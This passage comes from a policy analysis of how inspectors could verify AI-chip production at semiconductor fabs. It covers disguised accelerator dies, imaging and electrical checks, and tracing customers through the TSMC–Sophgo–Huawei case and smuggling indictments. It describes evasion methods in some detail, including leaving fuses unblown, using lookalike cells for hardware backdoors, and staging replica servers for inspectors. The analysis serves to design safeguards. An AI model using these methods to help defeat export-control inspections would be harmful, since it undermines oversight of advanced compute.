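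But most people who can recognise a disguised accelerator learned to do so in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States, the Netherlands or China. An inspector from a country without a chip industry would need years of training, and a company in one of those countries might then offer them a well-paid job. Chen's move from TSMC to its supplier illustrates the risk. A licence could bar former inspectors from working for chip companies for several years, but the inspectorate would have to compensate them adequately.

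With on-site data review, the fab's records would stay in a locked room on the premises. Inspectors could search them on a computer with no outside connection and take away only their conclusions. Cryptographic commitments would expose any change to the records between visits.

The INF inspections led to a dispute over how inspectors would store data. The X-ray system at Votkinsk, called CargoScan, still wasn't in use 20 months after inspections began, and Soviet officials raised concerns about how the Americans would store its magnetic tapes. In March 1990 the plant sent out three missile-carrying railcars without letting the Americans X-ray them, and the US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and the system was working by the end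 of the month. The parties to a fab agreement should therefore settle what inspectors may store before anyone installs a computer. They could follow the practice at Votkinsk, where inspectors wrote their measurements on agreed forms and each country kept an original of the monthly report.

On-site review would also make the inspectors' work harder, because they couldn't easily consult colleagues or compare the data with another fab's. If the company controlled the computer they used, it could see which lots they searched for and learn whom they suspected.

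**Yes-or-no instruments** would measure something secret and display only whether it matched the declaration. The chemical weapons rules already allow a simple version, in which the host limits the analysis of a sample to whether it contains any of the listed chemicals. Britain and Norway built a prototype for checking nuclear warheads without revealing their design. It measured radiation from a container and showed only a red or green light. A fab version might compare a wafer's pattern with a stored reference for the declared product without ever showing anyone the image.

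The company would fear that such a device secretly recorded the pattern, and the inspectors would fear that somebody had rigged it to show green. The two sides could build several identical devices, let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart, and keep the one in use under both sides' seals. Harack and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale, a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run calculations on private data. A fab could use a small computer of this kind to compare test results with declared yields. This would help protect the yield figure, which managed access can't protect.

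A single light also gives inspectors little information about what caused a red result. If the device wrongly showed red for 1% of honest wafers, 229 checks a month would produce at least one false alarm in about nine months out of ten. Because an operator could otherwise blame every red light on the device, the agreement would have to let inspectors follow up with a more revealing examination, perhaps by one inspector whom both sides had approved.

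A licence would probably need all four. Inspectors could see lot numbers, masks and wafer counts directly, leave the recipes covered, and check yields only through a computer that both sides had tested.

### Keeping inspectors independent

Inspectors who spend years in the same plant may start to sympathise with the people they are checking, which regulators call capture. The NRC worried about this from the start, and an early NRC document on the programme lists precautions such as choosing experienced inspectors, limiting their time at each site and keeping them in frequent contact with their supervisors. It describes the presence of colleagues as the best protection. The agency also discourages its resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees.

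A limit on how long an inspector stays has to balance objectivity against knowledge of the plant. The NRC (1997) thought that moving residents after five years had helped keep them objective, but it was preparing to try seven years to avoid losing that knowledge. The limit is now seven years. The OPCW also has a seven-year limit, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a brain drain.

Rotating fab inspectors would also increase the risk to trade secrets. An inspector who moved from a TSMC plant to one in China would know TSMC's methods, and a strict limit on length of service would steadily put former inspectors on the job market. At Votkinsk, the American team leaders mostly served for a month or two at a time, and several returned for further tours. A fab inspectorate could likewise use short tours, rotating each inspector among one company's plants. Inspectors would gain experience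 without settling in at one plant, and would never see a competitor's process.

Pressure can also come from the inspectors' own agency. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, though it will keep two resident inspectors at each plant. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this partly by the plants' improved record and partly by how few problems some inspections had found. The following month, Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that by 2028 the plants would lead the mock attacks that test their security, with the NRC observing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares the new drills to professional wrestling and blames years of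 lobbying by the industry.

If inspectors find no violations at a fab for years, the operator may be honest, may be afraid of being caught, or may have learned to cheat well. A clean record is therefore a weaker reason for fewer inspections at a fab than a good safety record may be at another plant. To test whether the checks still work, the inspectorate could secretly arrange for a few mislabelled lots to enter production and see whether its resident inspectors find them.

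## Accelerator dies disguised as permitted products

Suppose the operator of the imaginary fab declares 500 accelerator wafers a month as network-chip wafers. The wafer count is still correct, so inspectors can find the accelerators only by identifying the chips on the wafers.

A disguised accelerator die is falsely labeled. The fab makes one design and declares another, and an inspector who can tell the two apart will catch the lie. Dual-use and upgradeable chips, however, match their declarations. A dual-use die declared as a graphics chip really is one, but customers can put it in a gaming PC or in a server that runs AI. An upgradeable chip is within the limits when it leaves the fab and becomes more powerful later, when someone switches on idle circuits or joins it to other dies. Comparing wafers with their declarations exposes only false labels, so an agreement has to settle in advance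 how to count dual-use and upgradeable chips.

### Graphics dies that go into both games and servers

Nvidia already uses the same dies in gaming and data-centre cards. Nvidia's white paper on its Ada chips gives the AD102 die an area of 608.5 mm² and 144 processor blocks, each with four matrix units. The die goes into the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40, a data-centre card that the company recommends for AI training as well as graphics. A later Nvidia paper lists the same die in a workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, and describes a 750 mm² successor, GB202. The gaming RTX 5090 uses GB202 with 170 of its 192 blocks enabled, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, while the professional RTX PRO 6000 has 188. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close* adds that the professional card comes in a server edition.

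The last column of the table is total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's matrix arithmetic, calculated from Nvidia's published peak speeds.

| Card | Die | Main market | Blocks enabled | Memory | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4090 | AD102 | Gaming | 128 of 144 | 24 GB | About 5,300 |
| L40 | AD102 | Data centres | 142 of 144 | 48 GB | About 2,900 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | AD102 | Workstations | 142 of 144 | 48 GB | About 5,800 |
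| RTX PRO 6000 | GB202 | Workstations and servers | 188 of 192 | 96 GB | About 8,100 |

The gaming card has a higher rating than the data-centre card. The L40 has half the rating of the RTX 6000 Ada, although both have 142 blocks enabled and the same 300-watt power limit. Nvidia presumably creates that difference with fuses or software after the wafer is finished. The main American threshold of 4,800 falls between the ratings, so the same die can be above or below it depending on the card. An inspector looking at an AD102 wafer couldn't tell which card each die would end up in, and the fab might not know either.

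Counting transistors doesn't help much, because AD102 has 76.3 billion and GH100, the die in Nvidia's H100 training accelerator, has 80 billion, according to The Next Platform. Memory connections are a much better guide. AD102 has 384 data lines to ordinary graphics memory and GB202 has 512, whereas a single HBM stack has 1,024, or 2,048 in the newest generation. A die connected to four stacks therefore needs at least 4,096 data lines.

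That separates graphics dies from today's training chips, but it doesn't settle whether graphics dies should count. A wafer holds about 89 dies of AD102's size, according to the standard dies-per-wafer formula. If a fab made 1,000 such wafers a month at a 50% yield, classifying the product as permitted would remove more than 100,000 good dies from the account in under three months. The suggested limit on undetected theft from the imaginary fab was 100,000 dies for a whole year.

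### Accelerators with circuits switched off

Designers switch off working parts of a die as well as faulty ones. The RTX 4090 has 16 of its 144 blocks switched off, and some of those probably work. A designer could turn a covered accelerator into a weaker, permitted product the same way.

A microscope image shows every block, including the disabled ones, so it overstates what the chip can do when it leaves the fab. An electrical test measures only the active circuits, so it may understate what the chip could do later. Inspectors need both results and need to know how the designer disabled the blocks. Someone with the right software can lift a software limit. A blown fuse is permanent, but inspectors would still have to confirm from the layout that nothing else controls the block.

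Wafers for the full and reduced versions are identical until somebody blows the fuses, at wafer test or later. An operator could therefore declare 1,000 wafers as the reduced version and leave the fuses on some dies intact. To catch this, inspectors should test randomly chosen chips after the last production step, when nobody has a legitimate reason to change them again.

Imaging may also fail to show what a circuit does. Engineers build chips from a library of small standard circuits called cells. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) compared electron-microscope images of cells from four processes, from 90 nm down to 28 nm. Every library had cells that looked the same but did different things, usually because one gave the opposite output to the other. The 28 nm library was the most vulnerable. In one pair of lookalike cells, one holds a wire permanently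 at 0 and the other holds it permanently at 1, and a wire like that could determine whether a block of the chip is on.

Dorschel and colleagues used lookalike cells to build a backdoor into a small open-source processor design, and it was invisible in the kind of images they had. Sharper or more specialised images might distinguish some of the lookalikes. It is cheaper for designers to avoid those cells, and the researchers expect this to have little effect on chip area or speed. A licence could require designers to avoid them in any circuit that controls a disabled feature.

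The simplest rule would be to count each die at the highest performance its silicon could reach, unless the designer proves that any reduction is permanent. This would overstate the performance of dies whose disabled blocks are broken, but not by much. For the RTX 4090, counting all 144 blocks instead of 128 would add 12.5% to its counted performance.

### Dies that become an accelerator in the package

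Some accelerators are made from several kinds of die that are only joined at a packaging plant. AMD's MI300X has eight small compute dies stacked on four larger dies, which hold the connections to the eight HBM stacks around them. An inspector who examined a wafer of the compute dies would find plenty of matrix units but no HBM connections, and a wafer of the larger dies would have HBM connections but no matrix units. An inspector who used a checklist that required both features to identify an accelerator would miss both wafers.

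The many fine contacts that link a die to its neighbours are a visible clue that it was designed for this kind of package. A chip meant to sit alone on a circuit board would not need them. However, ordinary desktop and server processors also combine several dies, so the contacts are only a reason to ask for more information. A licence could require the fab to declare every package that uses a die, and which other dies go into it. If a die later turned up in an undeclared package, inspectors would have something definite to investigate.

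Electrical tests on the wafer are less useful here, because a die that depends on a neighbour for memory can't run a realistic calculation alone. Inspectors have more options after assembly. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a way for circuits in one die to sense the electrical impedance of the power network it shares with the rest of the package. In experiments on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, the method detected tampering with a neighbouring die and with the interposer underneath, without extra hardware. To use it on an accelerator, inspectors would need a trusted die inside the package and a measurement from a genuine package for comparison. They could then learn that someone had changed the package, but not what the new parts compute.

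### Phone and network chips with oversized matrix units

Modern phone processors have a small matrix unit for tasks such as improving photos, so only an unusually large one suggests a disguised accelerator. The AD102 die in the RTX 6000 Ada has a TPP of about 9.6 per square millimetre. If a designer gave half of a 160 mm² phone chip to similar circuits, the chip would have a TPP of about 770, more than twice the 320 of the ordinary phone chip described earlier. About eight such chips would match the theoretical performance of one RTX 6000 Ada.

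Phone chips would be a poor substitute for AI accelerators in practice, because they have slow memory and no fast way to exchange data with each other. A designer who wanted to train AI on them would also have to enlarge their connections to memory and to other chips, which would make the disguise much less convincing.

Network chips are better cover because many already have a large die, fast links to other chips and a lot of on-die memory. Some, including chips in Broadcom's Jericho line, use HBM to hold traffic that is waiting to be forwarded. A packaging plant that ordered HBM for a network chip wouldn't look suspicious, so inspectors would have to measure the chip's matrix units. If these took up 5% of the die, the designer might plausibly say that they analyse traffic. That would be hard to believe at 40%, but there is no obvious cutoff in between. A limit on total matrix performance,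 whatever the chip is for, would avoid arguments about the designer's intent.

### What the checks can see

A layout file contains every shape on the chip, so a reviewer with suitable software could count the multipliers, add up the memory and find every connection to HBM or another die. This is the most informative check, provided the fab printed that file. Bloom, Narahari and Simha explain in *Fab Forensics* that even an honest fab edits a customer's layout slightly to suit its machines, for example by widening lines that are too fine to print. They propose security chips in the fab's computers that log and sign each edit, with a fingerprint of the log printed on the die. This should expose a dishonest employee, but they assume that the fab's owner is trustworthy, and a licence inspector can't make that assumption.

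Measuring a die's area is quick and distinguishes a 100 mm² phone processor from a 750 mm² graphics die, but it can't distinguish a large graphics or network die from an accelerator.

Infrared photography reveals more for very little money. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths just over 1,000 nm, so a camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the die, as Huang (2023) does in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*. At Huang's resolution of 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres per pixel, individual logic gates are too small to see, but memory blocks and connection circuits are visible. Huang expects that even on chips made below 10 nm, an examiner could determine the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns. AD102's 144 processor blocks average at most about 2 mm across. A block of that size would span more than 1,000 pixels, so inspectors should be able to count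 them.

*Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang's blog version on Bunnie Studios, shows how to adapt a $180 camera for infrared chip inspection. An earlier project used a tool that cost roughly a million dollars. The method needs bare silicon on the back of the chip. Finished wafers usually have that, but they are thicker than packaged dies, so someone would have to test whether the pictures are clear enough. Some newer processes, such as Intel's 18A, put power wiring on the back, where the metal would block the view. Huang also warns that without the chip's design, an examiner doesn't know what to look for.

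To see individual cells, inspectors have to destroy the die. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well such an inspection detects changes, using four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. One team altered the design files in 40 places so they no longer matched the chips. Another team milled and etched the chips from the back, photographed them with an electron microscope and searched for the mismatches among 3.4 million cells. It found 37 of the 40. The three it missed were all on the 28 nm chip, where the search also raised 360 false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues later applied a better method to the same images and found every change.

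Imaging one or two square millimetres of each chip took 23 to 53 hours, plus a few hours of computing. At the speed achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about two and a half years to image all of AD102, and leading-edge chips have finer details than the 28 nm chip.

If the operator has replaced the entire chip, fab inspectors have an easier job than Puschner and colleagues did, because they don't have to find one altered cell in a million. A patch 0.05 mm square would contain nearly 4,000 cells at the density of the 28 nm chip, and imaging it at the same speed would take about six minutes once the sample was ready. A few patches in unpredictable places should be enough to distinguish an accelerator from an unrelated network chip. They might miss an accelerator that shared large parts of its design with a permitted product, so inspectors should include areas where the two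 ought to differ.

X-rays could avoid the destruction, but they are either too blurred or too slow:

- Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nm, enough to see the transistors in a modern chip. The researchers needed a building-sized X-ray source and had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) gives the collection time as 40 hours, which a better source could in theory reduce to one. On flat samples, the institute has reached 18.9 nm.
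- Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, used a laboratory instrument and reached 75–80 nm on an old 130 nm chip. Scanning 1,200 cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube about 11 micrometres wide, took just over ten hours, although they think two would have been enough. They had to thin the chip first. Commercial X-ray scanners typically manage only 300 nm to 1 micrometre.

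*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 4 nm record, acknowledges that such methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. The methods may still help settle a dispute about one small area of one chip.

Electrical tests are the easiest to do in large numbers because the fab already tests every die. Inspectors could add a timed matrix calculation to these tests. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that functional checks give little protection against changes that leave a chip's normal behaviour intact. For example, a network chip would pass if its extra matrix units stayed off during the test.

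The table sets these checks against the four kinds of chip.

| Check | Graphics die | Accelerator with circuits off | Dies that need each other | Oversized matrix unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout review | Shows full capability, but not the market | Shows the circuits and what controls them | Shows the links to other dies | Shows its size |
| Die size | Looks like an accelerator | Looks like an accelerator | Looks harmless if the dies are small | Little help |
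| HBM connections | Absent | Present in most current designs | May be on another die | Possibly absent |
| Infrared image | Can count the blocks | Can't tell which blocks are off | May show the links | May show a large unexplained area |
| Electron microscope | Confirms which design it is | May miss the setting of a switch | Shows one die at a time | Shows it if examiners look there |
| Electrical test | Gives the present speed | Misses what is off | Works best on the whole package | Works if the unit is on |

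### Are AI chips easy to tell apart?

In the notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe AI chips and other chips made with the same processes, such as smartphone chips, as "easily differentiated". They rely mainly on two features, large amounts of HBM and specialised matrix units, and say the distinction holds "as a snapshot" of current designs.

The claim is clearly right for the example given. An inspector could easily tell a B300 die from a phone processor by measuring it, and the HBM connections remove any doubt. Since Nvidia's HBM-based accelerators make up so much of today's market, the claim covers most of the computing power that regulators would want to count under a licence.

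But matrix units don't distinguish an accelerator from a graphics chip, because graphics chips have them too (AD102 has 576). HBM does, but it is added later, so inspectors inside the fab can see only the connections for it, and only if they have the layout or a good image. The same draft acknowledges that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside. So "easily" is fair for a specialist with full access to the chip, but less so for a resident inspector looking at wafers in the fab.

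The claim also describes chips whose designers had no reason to hide anything and chose HBM because it makes the best accelerators. If a licence counted only chips with HBM, some designers would stop using it, and they could build on existing designs. The RTX PRO 6000 has no HBM, but it has 96 GB of graphics memory with a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second. Groq's first accelerator kept its data in memory on the die. Such chips would probably be less efficient for training large AI systems, but a state might accept that.

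This doesn't refute Scher and colleagues, who expect chip designs to change, but it does weaken their argument that monitoring would have little effect on other products. To close the gap, a licence would have to cover large graphics dies, including those in many gaming cards. HBM is a good basis for deciding which production lines to inspect first, but a definition of AI chips based on it would start to fail as soon as anyone had a reason to avoid using it.

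### Approved designs, reference dies and packaging checks

The fab could print a covered or borderline chip only after reviewers had examined and approved its layout. This would be much stricter than current American rules, under which regulators approve designers and largely rely on their datasheets. Reviewers would record the most powerful product that anyone could make from each die, which would settle the status of AD102 or a partly disabled accelerator before production began. To avoid being overwhelmed by TSMC's thousands of products, they could skip small dies with no links to other dies and anything made on an old process.

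Designers would worry about showing their layouts to an international body, so the review would probably have to take place on a computer both sides had checked. The review also would not detect a second, unapproved mask set. To detect one, inspectors would need to know which mask was in the lithography machine and what came out.

Inspectors could take some dies from the first production lot of each approved design, check one thoroughly against the layout, and keep the rest under seal as references. Later they would compare samples from the production line with these references. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) explains that comparing a chip with a known good sample is much faster than reverse engineering it, but doesn't reveal everything the chip does. Inspectors would therefore do the slow check once for each design and rely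 on the quick comparison after that.

This looks like the best defence against false labels, but it depends heavily on the first check. If the operator supplied a disguised accelerator as the reference for a network chip, every later match would confirm the false label. Each mask revision would also need a new reference, or legitimate design changes would trigger false alarms.

**Checks at packaging.** Inspectors at a packaging plant could identify a product like the MI300X even if each of its wafers had looked harmless on its own. They would have to watch the assembly or open samples, because the printing on a finished package is weak evidence of what is inside. Huang once opened a set of memory cards all labeled as the same 2 GB Kingston product and found very different chips.

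Packaging checks are least useful for graphics dies. Graphics memory sits on the circuit board rather than in the package, so a packaged AD102 may look the same whether it is going into a gaming card or a server. Approving the design would establish how powerful the die is, and comparing the die with a reference die would confirm that the fab had made the approved design, but neither could show where the die was going. An agreement would have to either count every large graphics die as covered or track the cards to their buyers.

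## Checking who the fab's customers are

Inspectors can count a die correctly and confirm its design but still not know who will use it, because the company that ordered it may be buying for someone else.

A designer such as Nvidia orders the wafers, a packaging company adds the memory, and the chips then go to a buyer, which may be a server builder such as Dell, a distributor or a small reseller. An operator runs them in a data centre, sometimes for its own paying customers. The foundry has a contract with the designer and often deals with the packager, but it rarely has contact with the buyer or the operator. An agreement that only capped world production could work without that contact, but one that barred some users from having the chips, or made operators declare their clusters, would require tracing the chips.

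### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020 because of American export controls. In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), reprinting Reuters. Evertiq reported that TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips at 7 nm or below that were suitable for AI. Verdict noted that the United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. The United States issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule the same month.

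Accounts of how the die got into Huawei's accelerator are still allegations. BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* cites two unnamed people familiar with the American investigation for the main claim, that the chip Sophgo ordered matched the one in the 910B. TechSpot relays the rest of their account, that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which gave it to TSMC. Sophgo denies any connection and says it sent TSMC evidence of this, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. TSMC denies delivering anything to Huawei after September 2020, which could be true even if Sophgo passed the dies on.

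It is unclear what Sophgo told TSMC about who would use the chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that a foundry can't tell from a design who developed it or who will end up with it, but that this order should probably have made TSMC suspicious anyway. The die had tens of billions of transistors, and the customer was a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware.

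CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies, while TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* says TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million chips to the matching design. Both could be right, since some of the dies TSMC made may have failed or never reached Huawei. If the dies measured about 665 mm², like those Epoch AI describes in the 910C, and 70% of them worked, 2 to 3 million good dies would need roughly 36,000 to 54,000 wafers. Those wafers would be only 0.2–0.3% of TSMC's annual capacity, but the dies would be 20 to 30 times the 100,000 suggested earlier as a yearly limit on undetected losses from the imaginary fab.

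In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. American rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, so a penalty that large would imply sales of at least $500 million. It would also be unusually severe. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. Taiwan News reported that the Commerce Department had taken no formal action against TSMC as of April 2025, and neither side appears to have announced a settlement since.

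In October 2025, a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had still found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C. Huawei was probably using stockpiled dies, so even a complete ban on new orders came too late to stop it.

### What would have exposed the order sooner

Wafer and die accounts wouldn't have helped. If the allegations are right, TSMC accurately recorded both the dies it made and the customer that ordered them. Sophgo designs AI chips, so even a truthful description of the product would have looked normal.

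Checking the customer's name against a blacklist would also have failed, because Sophgo wasn't on one until January 2025. A more thorough check would look for beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that sellers collect details of a high-risk customer's parent companies, shareholders, directors and data-centre addresses, then use software to search them for links to restricted companies. This could expose a shell company, but a search of shareholdings wouldn't find the alleged link between Sophgo and Huawei, which was a design file.

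Evidence that Sophgo had designed the chip would have been more useful. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip at 5 nm costs more than $500 million. A 7 nm design costs less, but a licence could still require an unfamiliar customer to show who designed its chip and how it paid them. TSMC might also have had older Huawei layouts to compare with Sophgo's, if its contracts allowed the comparison.

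The licence could also require the fab to compare a customer's orders with its plausible sales. At one die per accelerator, 2 million dies would make 2 million accelerators, half the 4 million Hopper chips that Nvidia reported by October 2025. A little-known company could hardly sell that many without anyone noticing the servers.

Before the total became implausible, the fab could limit a new customer to 500 wafers, enough for 28,000 good dies of this size, and start more only after the customer had shown where those dies went. Production alone takes about five months, so an honest start-up might wait most of a year for its second batch. Regulators could reduce the harm by applying the rule only to new customers that order covered chips, and by accepting signed purchase contracts until the first chips arrive.

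Reports from packagers would probably have given the earliest physical evidence. Suppose Sophgo had to name its packaging company in advance, and that company had to report every die it received, the HBM it attached and the product it shipped. If the dies never arrived, inspectors would know within weeks of the fab shipping them. If they did arrive, inspectors could visit the plant and see whose product it was making. A packager that was part of the scheme could file false reports, so inspectors would have to check its HBM purchases against the memory companies' records.

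A teardown by TechInsights exposed the order. An inspectorate could do the same by regularly buying accelerators from every brand and opening them. If the dies carried readable identifiers, it could trace each one back to an order. This is cheap, but it works only after the chips are on sale, and a state could avoid it by keeping them all in its own data centres.

Foundries can investigate customers too. TSMC dropped the Singapore company PowerAIR in 2025 after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware. But a foundry earns money from every order it accepts, so someone else needs to review its investigations. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accredited auditors, plus software that compares sellers' customer reports with their shipment records, since a seller could leave a customer out of its reports to avoid scrutiny.

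False statements about customers would also need to be illegal where the fab is. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, June 2026) reported that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, though its government was considering restrictions.

Strict rules on checking customers can hurt ordinary buyers. The American rule of November 2026 made it harder for foundries to rely on what customers tell them, partly to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries (이). Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The affected processes include 16 and 14 nm, which are about a decade old, and the disruption threatens the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars.

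### Following a chip from the fab to a server

Even a genuine designer can lose track of its chips after selling them. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, but others buy through server builders, distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, whereas the resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. Under current American rules, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips, though ignoring warning signs doesn't excuse them. Shavit's proposal to hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip would be much stricter.

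To make that workable, the sender and receiver could both sign a list of serial numbers at every hand-over, and the sender would remain responsible until the receiver confirmed delivery. The packager would link each die's identifier to the serial number of the finished accelerator, and the server builder would link accelerators to servers. The imaginary fab's 135,000 accelerators a month would fill about 17,000 eight-chip servers, a manageable number of records for a database.

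Inspectors would then compare these lists with invoices, transport documents and warehouse logs. Since companies can forge all of these, someone eventually has to look at the chips. Avellar and Grunewald used their own judgement, not tests, to rate several ways to confirm where chips are.

| Check | Their rating | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export documents | Low | Companies can forge them |
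| Remote video inspection | Medium | Staff can stage the scene or use AI to fake the video |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and staff can stage this too |
| Random requests to send back a chip | High | Needs a register of owners, and staff may swap serial numbers |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Doesn't work until someone installs the chip |

The high rating for on-site inspection seems too generous given a 2026 American indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe. Prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, including an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up non-working replicas of the missing servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read the stickers might have noticed nothing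 wrong. Inspectors should switch on a random sample of servers and verify each chip's identity with a cryptographic test that relies on the secret key inside the chip.

Another 2026 case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer. Dubitsky (2026), in *Nvidia*, reports that customs records analysed by Bloomberg show its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 AI chips. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims*, writes that American inspectors reportedly found Nvidia equipment still sealed at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre, which led the Commerce Department to open an investigation. Both are secondary accounts, and sealed boxes don't prove smuggling, because a data centre that was late installing its servers would also have them. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices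 raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) adds to the suspicion, but as of mid-November the authorities were still investigating whether any chips had gone to China.

A licence should require customers to name their large creditors as well as their owners, because a lender with a claim on a customer's entire business can have great influence over it without owning any shares. In Megaspeed's case, Dubitsky cites a Financial Times report that a Singapore arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba lent money to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral.

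Random return requests would suit a customer of this size. An inspectorate would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office. If one in ten of the 136,000 chips were missing, 22 requests would have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the extra work would be small. A 24-hour deadline seems better, because 48 hours may be long enough to fly a chip back from China.

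### What a location check can show

Timing a chip's replies gives more frequent information about its location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal took at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 400 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China.

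Slowing the reply only makes the chip look farther away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an unusually fast private line could make a chip look closer than it is if inspectors estimate distance from typical network speeds. Inspectors can avoid this by assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which would widen the 400 km limit to 600 km. They would still have to protect the servers that take the measurements, because anyone who controlled them could fake the results.

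Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have built a basic version of the check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. But chips can't reply from a sealed box, so the check would have revealed nothing about the equipment waiting in Malaysia. A missing reply is also hard to interpret. CSIS points out that many data centres restrict outside connections or have none, and that large operators rarely run all their chips at once.

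Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, since a company in China can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule is meant to address this. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is the combined rating of about 760 H100s. A fab would have no way to check this, because the operator can change who rents its chips years after they leave the factory.

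### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct American regulators to require some of these checks for exported AI chips. The version introduced in May 2025 would have made location verification mandatory within 180 days of becoming law. According to CSIS, critics objected that major design changes usually take two to three years, although supporters thought a software update might be enough.

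The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a weaker version in March 2026. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the commerce secretary has up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a location check or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so a company might have time to prepare. The Super Micro indictment suggests that her concern is justified.

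The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

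The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. Congress was considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December.

An international agreement couldn't simply adopt the American system. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after claims that the chip could be used to track users or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. China would be unlikely to accept location checks run by an American company, so the parties would probably have to operate the servers together and inspect the software.

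Tracking built into chips also depends on the designer. Nvidia can add it to its products, but if Huawei secretly designed the die that Sophgo ordered, Huawei would have had good reason to leave tracking out. A fab licence could forbid the fab to print any covered design without an approved location feature. Reviewers would check the layout for the necessary circuits before production, and inspectors would test the feature in finished chips.

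## What a diverted production line would look like

A front company has to deceive the fab to divert chips. The fab's own employees, owners or government could also divert them, and they can alter the fab's records. None of them would need a separate production line.

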